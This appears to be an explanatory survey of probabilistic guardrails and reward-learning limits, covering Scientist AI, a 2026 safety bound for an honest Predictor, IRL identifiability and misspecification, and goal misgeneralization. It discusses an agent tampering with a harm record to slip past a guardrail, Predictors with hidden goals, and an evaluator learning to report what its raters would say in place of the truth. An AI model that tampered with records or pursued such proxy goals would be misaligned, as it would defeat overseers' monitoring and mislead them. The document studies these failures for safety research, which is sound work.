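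Harm must also be recorded reliably. Suppose H marks harm that has occurred under one theory, and harm that the record shows under another. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. If an agent tampers with the record, the theory about the record begins to predict the data better. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories until the recording first fails. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm.

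### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI to supply the missing posterior. Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. A *world model* would generate cause-and-effect theories and weight them by how well they explain the data. An *inference machine* would use these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

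The argument for Scientist AI's safety is that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but could only output probabilities, and its training would have a single correct solution that leaves no room for preferences about outcomes.

In the short term, the team plans to fine-tune an existing language model to generate hypotheses about what could go wrong if an agent carries out a request, and to estimate bounds on the worst cases. In the longer term, it wants to train a new system from scratch, partly on examples that the world model generates. The resulting guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. The team acknowledges that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

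### A posterior over statements

The formal argument came in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in a version dated 14 July 2026. It concerns one component, the Predictor, which would estimate the probability that a statement in natural language, mathematics or code is true. Its target is the posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x) = P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

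where P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world, D_n is a fixed set of n observations, y is the statement and x is the context. The prior should be broad, and could favour models with short descriptions. The Predictor's own estimate is Q(y | x).

Most text contains claims rather than facts, so the first step is to label each item. Measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts. Everything else is labelled a *communication act*, a record that someone said something. If a website claims that the Earth accelerates upwards, the data record as fact that the website made the claim, and the system has to infer whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Predictor will learn from this to explain what people say without imitating it.

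The inference works by marginalising over unobserved statements. An *Explainer* proposes statements that might help explain a question, and the Predictor gives each a probability. Whenever a source makes a claim, the proposed statements must include one saying that the claim is true. For example, if the question is whether a chemical is toxic, the Explainer might propose that the manufacturer's test was faulty. If the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, and puts the chance of toxicity at 0.8 if the test was faulty and 0.1 if it wasn't, the probability that the chemical is toxic is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. When there are many possible statements, the system averages over a random sample of them.

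Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The data stay fixed during a training run, the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after deployment. The paper calls such a Predictor honest, even though it can still be wrong, because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the set of possible models, up to approximation error.

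Publishing a forecast may change the event it predicts. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% plus half of whatever probability the system announces. Announcing 10% would raise the chance to 15%, but announcing 20% would make it 20%, matching the forecast. The code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, searches for such a matching value. If there are several, it must choose between them using explicit criteria that people can audit.

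### When the system declines to answer

Before releasing an answer q, the guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event H if the system releases it with the probability if it stays silent:

$$\Delta = \big[\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid c,\ \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid c,\ \text{stay silent})\big]_+$$

Here c is the context, and logit p is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if Δ is at least α. In this paper, α is a limit on added risk, not a share of the posterior.

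Because the rule compares odds, it is strict about rare harms. If releasing an answer raises the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, Δ is 1.1. If it raises the chance from 20% to 21%, Δ is only 0.06, although the increase in probability is 50 times larger. With α = 0.5, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second.

The rule uses the posterior average instead of the most cautious plausible theory, so a correct minority can again be outweighed. In the committee of ten, suppose every member puts the risk of silence at 1%. Releasing the answer raises the average to 6.9%, and Δ is 2.0, so a strict limit would still stop it. But if only one member in a thousand predicts 60%, Δ is 0.06, which the same limit might allow.

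### The 2026 safety bound

With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and a deployment based on it should be as safe as one based on the posterior itself. The theorem addresses what could happen before that, when training might produce a Predictor that is still inaccurate and also dangerous. "Dangerous" means that its guarded deployment would raise the log-odds of H above a limit A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The argument has three steps:

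1. Group all possible Predictors into bands with a similar training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, and let C be a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band.
3. In every band, the share after training is at most C × R, so the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is also at most C × R.

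For example, if R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most 0.1%. The argument depends on whether R and C really are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where harming 100 users might require wrongly approving 100 replies to each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

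But mistakes can share a cause, as they can in ensembles of reward models. If a single misunderstanding of what makes a user vulnerable led to all 10,000 wrong approvals, and 1% of Predictors had it, the share would be 1%. The paper acknowledges in general terms that a systematic misreading that happened to favour H would be dangerous, and that its estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are weakens if harmful mistakes lie along directions that the training loss barely penalises.

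The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal about the consequences of deployment, so nothing in it directly favours dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if danger correlates with something it does respond to. Nobody can compute R or C directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove it.

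The safety argument also assumes that a deployment based on the exact posterior would stay below A_safe, which the rule for single answers doesn't ensure. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 50 answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of harm. If the increases add up, the odds of harm rise by a factor of about 90. The guardrail also treats silence as safe, and the paper says that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

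The claim that the Predictor will be accurate depends on other assumptions. At least one of the possible causal models must be correct, the data must be informative enough to identify the causal structure, and nobody can have selected that data to steer the system. The Predictor must also understand what statements mean in areas where it has seen mostly claims and few facts. The paper gives only a list of requirements for the procedure that separates claims from facts, and it reports no experiments.

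Bengio and colleagues state that their bound covers only harm that arises because the Predictor has developed hidden goals. It doesn't cover errors from a lack of data or computation, misuse of accurate answers, or manipulation of the priors or training data. It also measures safety against the posterior rather than the real world, so it can't show that the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard. The paper only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the Predictor might have learned things that it can't express as statements. It leaves prompt injection, groups of interacting Predictors and agents built around a Predictor to future work, although guarding AI agents is one of the main intended uses in the 2025 proposal.

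## When does the posterior itself mislead?

The previous section's bounds assume an exact posterior over a list of theories that includes the true one. But even an exact posterior can give bad answers to safety queries. Several rewards may explain the demonstrations equally well, however many demonstrations there are. The true task, or how the demonstrator makes choices, may be missing from the model. Where the demonstrations provide no evidence, the answer comes from the prior.

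### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what would remain uncertain about the reward if the learner had unlimited demonstrations. Their reward functions R(s, a, s′) may depend on the state, the action and the next state. A reward is *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a group of candidates but can't single one out. They describe each group by the changes one can make to a reward without changing the behaviour. Two kinds of change are especially important.

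*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot gains a state's potential on entering the state and loses it on leaving, so the additions cancel out along a route.

*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average the same:

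$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_1(s,a,s')]$$

The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, known perfectly, determines the reward up to these two changes and no others. A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals less, because we see only which actions are best and not how bad the others are. Any reward R₂ with the same best actions fits. Formally, there must be a function Ψ, the new value of each state, such that

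$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when a is one of the best actions. In states that this demonstrator never visits, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it would not have been worth going there.

Suppose a walker can reach a gate in two steps, over a lawn or along a path. Under reward 1, stepping onto the lawn loses 3 points and reaching the gate earns 10. Reward 2 gives the lawn a potential of 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. Stepping onto the lawn then earns −3 + 9 = 6 points, and stepping from the lawn to the gate earns 10 − 10 = 0.

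Elsewhere in the park, a path runs beside a ditch, and the wind blows one in ten walkers into it. Reward 1 subtracts 20 points for landing in the ditch and nothing for staying on the path. Reward 2 adds 10 points for landing in the ditch and subtracts 3.33 for staying on the path.

| Safety query | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for stepping onto the lawn | −3 | 6 |
| Loss from crossing the lawn instead of taking the path | 3 | 3 |
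| The same loss with a discount factor of 0.5 | 3 | −1 (the lawn is better) |
| Points for landing in the ditch | −20 | 10 |
| Average points for walking beside the ditch | −2 | −2 |
| The same average when the wind blows walkers in half the time | −10 | 3.3 |

In the environment where the walks took place, each route is as good under one reward as under the other. But a single step can be good under one and bad under the other, so more walks could not answer a query like "is the reward here below −2?" The two rewards can also rate routes differently once the environment changes. Potential shaping is harmless if only the wind changes, but not if the robot plans with a different discount factor. Redistribution does harm as soon as the wind changes.

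Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of the last point. Wherever the transition probabilities of the new environment differ from the old ones, we can pick any average value and find a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and has that average in the new environment. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it can't be redistributed across next states, but a change in the transition probabilities can still make a shaped reward go wrong.

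Averaging is still a fair way to summarize the evidence. If rewards 1 and 2 have equal priors, they will have equal posteriors after a million walks, and a system that sums over both will give a probability of 0.5 that the ditch is harmful.

Other kinds of evidence leave less ambiguity about the reward. If people compare short fragments of behaviour and make Boltzmann-type mistakes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur in training. The mistakes help because people make them more often when two fragments are close in value, so their frequency shows the size of the difference, whereas perfect comparisons would show only the order. But the comparisons don't determine the rewards of transitions that cannot occur in training, and some of those transitions may become possible later.

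### When no hypothesis can mention the hazard

Suppose people in the park avoid birds that nest on the ground, and the system has no feature for nests. Its three hypotheses are the ones from the walker's table, in which each square of grass subtracts an extra 0, 1 or 2 points. They have equal priors, and β is 1. In 100 walks, people cross the lawn 80 times. On the other 20 walks, a nest lies in the way and they go round.

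If grass carries no extra penalty, a walker crosses it with probability 0.881 and goes around it with probability 0.119. If the penalty is 1 point, both probabilities are 0.5. After ten walks in the same proportions as the full 100, the odds favor the no-penalty hypothesis by about 5 to 1, and after all 100 they favor it by more than 16 million to 1.

The robot comes to a square with a nest and asks whether it may cross. The system represents the square only as grass, so it answers yes with near certainty. It treats the 20 detours as carelessness, since even a walker who doesn't mind grass sometimes goes around it. Observing more walks would only make the system more certain of its answer.

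Averaging helped with the lava because some hypotheses forbade it. It cannot help here, because all three hypotheses give the same answer whether or not a square has a nest.

### Wrong models of the demonstrator

The posterior can also mislead when the hypotheses include the true task but the likelihood misrepresents how people act on it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyze which errors of this kind still let a learner infer an accurate enough reward. They consider a learner with unlimited data that assumes one model of the demonstrator while another generates the data. They ask whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

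| Assumed model | The best policies come out right if | The whole ranking comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour) | no simple condition | only the weight of the bonus is wrong |
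| Always optimal | the model is exactly right and the demonstrator uses all the best actions | never |

The Boltzmann model is the most forgiving, since many kinds of imperfect people satisfy the condition for the best policies. But safety queries usually require more than the best policy. Suppose a demonstrator takes the best of three actions 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time by mistake, regardless of the consequences. One mistake loses 1 point and the other loses 1,000. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a loss of ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.9 points for both, so the learner identifies the best action but greatly underestimates the harm of the worst one. With β = 50, it would estimate a loss of only 0.06 points.

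A wrong β does not change the ranking if the learner can rescale all the rewards to compensate. It still changes the answer to any query that involves a number of points. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, every loss comes out twice as large. If the prior fixes the scale, as Brown and Niekum's does, the learner cannot rescale the rewards, and the theorem no longer guarantees even the ranking.

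None of the three models is guaranteed to give exactly the right best policies if the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong. In 2022 Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly right discount factor would lead to a nearly right reward, but left the question open. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if both rewards rank all policies the same way. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

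If the lawn has a potential of 1,000 instead of 10, stepping onto it earns 897 points and leaving it for the gate loses 990. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lawn route is worth 897 − 891 = 6 points, as before, against 9 for the path. With a discount factor of 0.89, it is worth 15.9 points against 8.9, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor makes the robot cross the lawn.

A prior that limited rewards to between −10 and 10 would exclude this example. Skalse and Abate say that their negative results may not hold for restricted sets of rewards. For example, if exactly one transition has a nonzero reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. The theorems therefore describe what can go wrong when inference relies on the data alone, and how often it goes wrong in a Bayesian system depends on the prior.

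In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to measure the effect of wrong models of human behaviour. They modelled eight departures from perfect planning, such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, by changing one part of the planning equation at a time, then computed exact posteriors from the simulated behaviour. They found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

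Suppose a short-sighted walker chooses between two routes. The first begins with pleasant shade, worth 2 points, and ends in nettles, worth −10. The second has neither. The walker considers only the first step, so with β = 1 they take the shady route 88% of the time. The robot at first thinks nettles are equally likely to be worth −10 points or 0. If it assumes that the walker plans ahead, seeing them take the shady route once lowers its probability that nettles are worth −10 from 0.5 to 0.0004. If it knows that the walker is short-sighted, the probability stays at 0.5.

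The robot doesn't need a perfect model of the human's biases. When Chan and colleagues gave it the right type of bias with inexact parameters, it still did better than with the noisily rational model. Correctly modelled biases could also reveal more about the human's reward than perfect planning. In their driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed overtakes on the right. In small random problems with ten states and 64 possible rewards, seven of the eight departures from rationality had at least one setting that revealed more than perfect rationality, given enough data.

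All these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that nobody knows a real person's true reward, and that any method of finding it would need its own assumptions about human bias. Their results therefore show how inaccurate the inferred reward can be when the model of human bias is wrong, but not which model fits real people.

The learner can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Freedman and colleagues found such errors to be catastrophic in some cases. If the gate to the dirt path were locked, every walker would cross the lawn, and a learner that didn't know about the lock would conclude that nobody minds walking on grass.

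### What 99% confidence about an unvisited state means

Suppose an agent claims to be 99% sure that a state is safe, although no demonstrator ever went there. That is odds of 99 to 1. The data multiply the agent's prior odds by how many times as likely the recorded choices are if the state is safe as if it is unsafe. If the choices would have been equally likely either way, the agent was already 99% sure before it saw any data. If it started at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the choices must have been 11 times as likely if the state is safe. If it started at 50%, they must have been 99 times as likely.

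So an engineer can ask where the factor came from. It might come from detours people made around the state, or from their choices about similar places, if the features link those places to the state. If nobody can point to such choices, the 99% comes from the designer's prior. A second designer who starts at 50% and uses the same data and method will report 50%, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not make their answers agree.

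A prior can be well founded, but the demonstrations cannot show that it is. Skalse and Abate give sufficient conditions for a 99% claim about the learned reward to be sound. The true reward must belong to some set of likely rewards with probability 99%, the learner must choose from that set, and the model of the demonstrator must be good enough for every reward in the set. The first condition is again an assumption about the world. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about robots that learn in one environment and work in another. If the robot can reach very different states in the two, the learned reward depends mostly on the preferences built into the learning algorithm.

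A guardrail that allows actions with a risk of up to 1% will let the first designer's agent into the state and keep the second designer's out. It would be more informative to report the answer under several reasonable priors and treat the query as unresolved if the answers differ.

### How far behaviour predicts behaviour elsewhere

One can also do without a prior and list everything that is consistent with the data. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do this for an observer who watches an AI system in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. They make four assumptions:

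- The system acts as if it had a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relationships between the variables in its environment.
- The model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.
- The system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its model.
- The observer sees the decisions, the circumstances and the utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

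These assumptions favor the observer, but the world model remains hidden, and several models may fit. The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference between their expected utilities according to the system, so it lies between −1 and 1. The observer can rule out a decision only if, under every world model that fits, some other decision is better.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this reading.

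Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with that reading. Treatment 1 works for the 40% the observer knows about and for anywhere from none to all of the rest, so its success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. Treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer can't say which treatment the system will choose. The table shows how the range changes with the assumptions.

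| What the observer can assume | Possible preference gap for treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| All four assumptions, and the change is known exactly | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but the system's model may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The new patients are older, and the observer knows only that 90% have the reading | −0.55 to 1 |
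| Blood pressure will work differently, but nobody knows how | −1 to 1 |

The possible range has a width of 2, so even the best case in the table leaves 60% of it open. In the last row, behaviour gives no information, and Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds for any data when the nature of the change is completely unknown.

The ranges can be narrower. If 90% of the training patients had the reading and the treatments worked as well for them as before, the gap would be at least 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Watching the system in several environments or knowing which variables influence which also tightens the bounds. The bounds apply to an observer who sees only behaviour, and one who could inspect the system's world model might do better.

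A posterior over the system's world models would give a single probability here, say 95% that it will choose treatment 1. The data are compatible with both choices, so the number would depend on the prior weights of the models that fit them.

### Training that fits two goals

The third row of the table assumes that the observer knows how closely the proxy matches the recorded outcome in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that agree with the intended one in training but differ from it later. It calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same best policies under every training condition.

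They prove that ambiguous training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new conditions. They assume that the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, which an agent with either goal does. The same tie arose in the park, where the walks could not separate the hypotheses that permit lava from those that forbid it. But a training run returns only one agent and leaves no record of the other possibility.

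Their example is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose the training set contains only code that the engineer judges correctly. The agent can learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say, and it gets full marks either way. The two reports differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training labels instead include mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is optimal for this feedback under all conditions reproduces the engineer's judgement.

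An AI trained to answer safety queries faces the same ambiguity, because it can learn either which actions are harmful or which actions its raters would call harmful. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals of their own, such as Scientist AI.

The result for error-free feedback shows what may happen but not how likely it is, and it assumes that nothing in the training method favours the intended goal. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, so the unintended goal may be likely or unlikely in practice. Friedl and colleagues report no experiments that would show which. They suggest looking for evidence inside the system, since their theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour.

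### Defences

The most direct defence against a missing hypothesis is to add more hypotheses. In the nest example, the log is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as likely under the hypothesis that people avoid nests almost no matter what as under the leading hypothesis. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis would dominate the posterior. This works only if the recordings include detours around nests and the system can tell a square with a nest from one without. If the walks took place in winter, when there were no nests, the new hypothesis would stay at one in a million and the robot would still cross.

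One can also enlarge the model of the demonstrator or learn it from data. Skalse and Abate describe two studies of this. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the model and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner which infers both at once from the same data, and prefers simple explanations, always has degenerate solutions available. For example, any log is consistent with a person who plans perfectly and wanted to do exactly what they did. Skalse and Abate doubt that a behavioural model can ever be completely free of error.

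A test of model fit can show that something is missing. The leading hypothesis in the nest example predicts about 12 detours in 100 walks, and the log contains 20, which is two and a half standard deviations too many. But if the system also estimates β, as many do, the estimate would settle at 0.69, the model would predict exactly 20 detours, and the test would not detect the problem. A test that also checks where the detours happened would show that they cluster around a few squares.

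Skalse and Abate note that researchers can already detect differences between human behaviour and data generated by the standard models, so a sensitive enough test might reject every simple model of a person. The engineer would then have to judge whether the mismatch matters for the query. Tests of fit also cannot check predictions about unvisited states, where there is no behaviour to compare them with.

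Another option is to reserve some prior weight for "none of these". This hypothesis needs a likelihood, and if that likelihood is vague, the data will favor any specific hypothesis that fits moderately well. Suppose the reserved hypothesis has a prior of 5% and predicts every choice with probability 0.5. After the 100 walks, its posterior is about one in 100 million, although it is the only one of the four that could have been right about the nests. The designer could instead fix its weight at 5% whatever the data show, and have it assign a 0.5 probability of harm to every action. The estimated risk then never falls below 2.5%. This is a reasonable way to account for the possibility that the model is wrong, but a guardrail with a 1% limit would block every action, including those that people have performed safely a thousand times.

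The best way to reduce ambiguity is to collect evidence where the hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose walkers can avoid the ditch by taking an inland route that costs 3 points, and β is 1. In a light wind, people walk beside the ditch 73% of the time under both reward 1 and reward 2. In a strong wind, almost everyone goes inland under reward 1 and almost nobody does under reward 2, so one inland walk favours reward 1 by about 560 to 1. Skalse and colleagues note that most sources of evidence leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and expect data from several environments to be more informative.

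*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to training. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1 point, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses 0.01 points on average, so ordinary training, which allows small shortfalls, may stop there. If the cheese is always elsewhere after deployment, that mouse scores 0.

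Their alternative is *minimax regret*. A second program picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the mouse trains to reduce this worst shortfall. If the mouse runs to the corner, the program picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. They prove that a policy whose worst shortfall is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of optimal under any mixture of the available mazes. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. In their grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they still sometimes produced a mouse with the wrong goal.

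The guarantee covers only mazes that the second program can generate, and it requires a reliable reward in the unusual ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. To protect the nests this way, someone would have to put nests in the simulator and take points away when the robot drives over one. A designer who knew to do that could have added nests to the hypotheses from the start.
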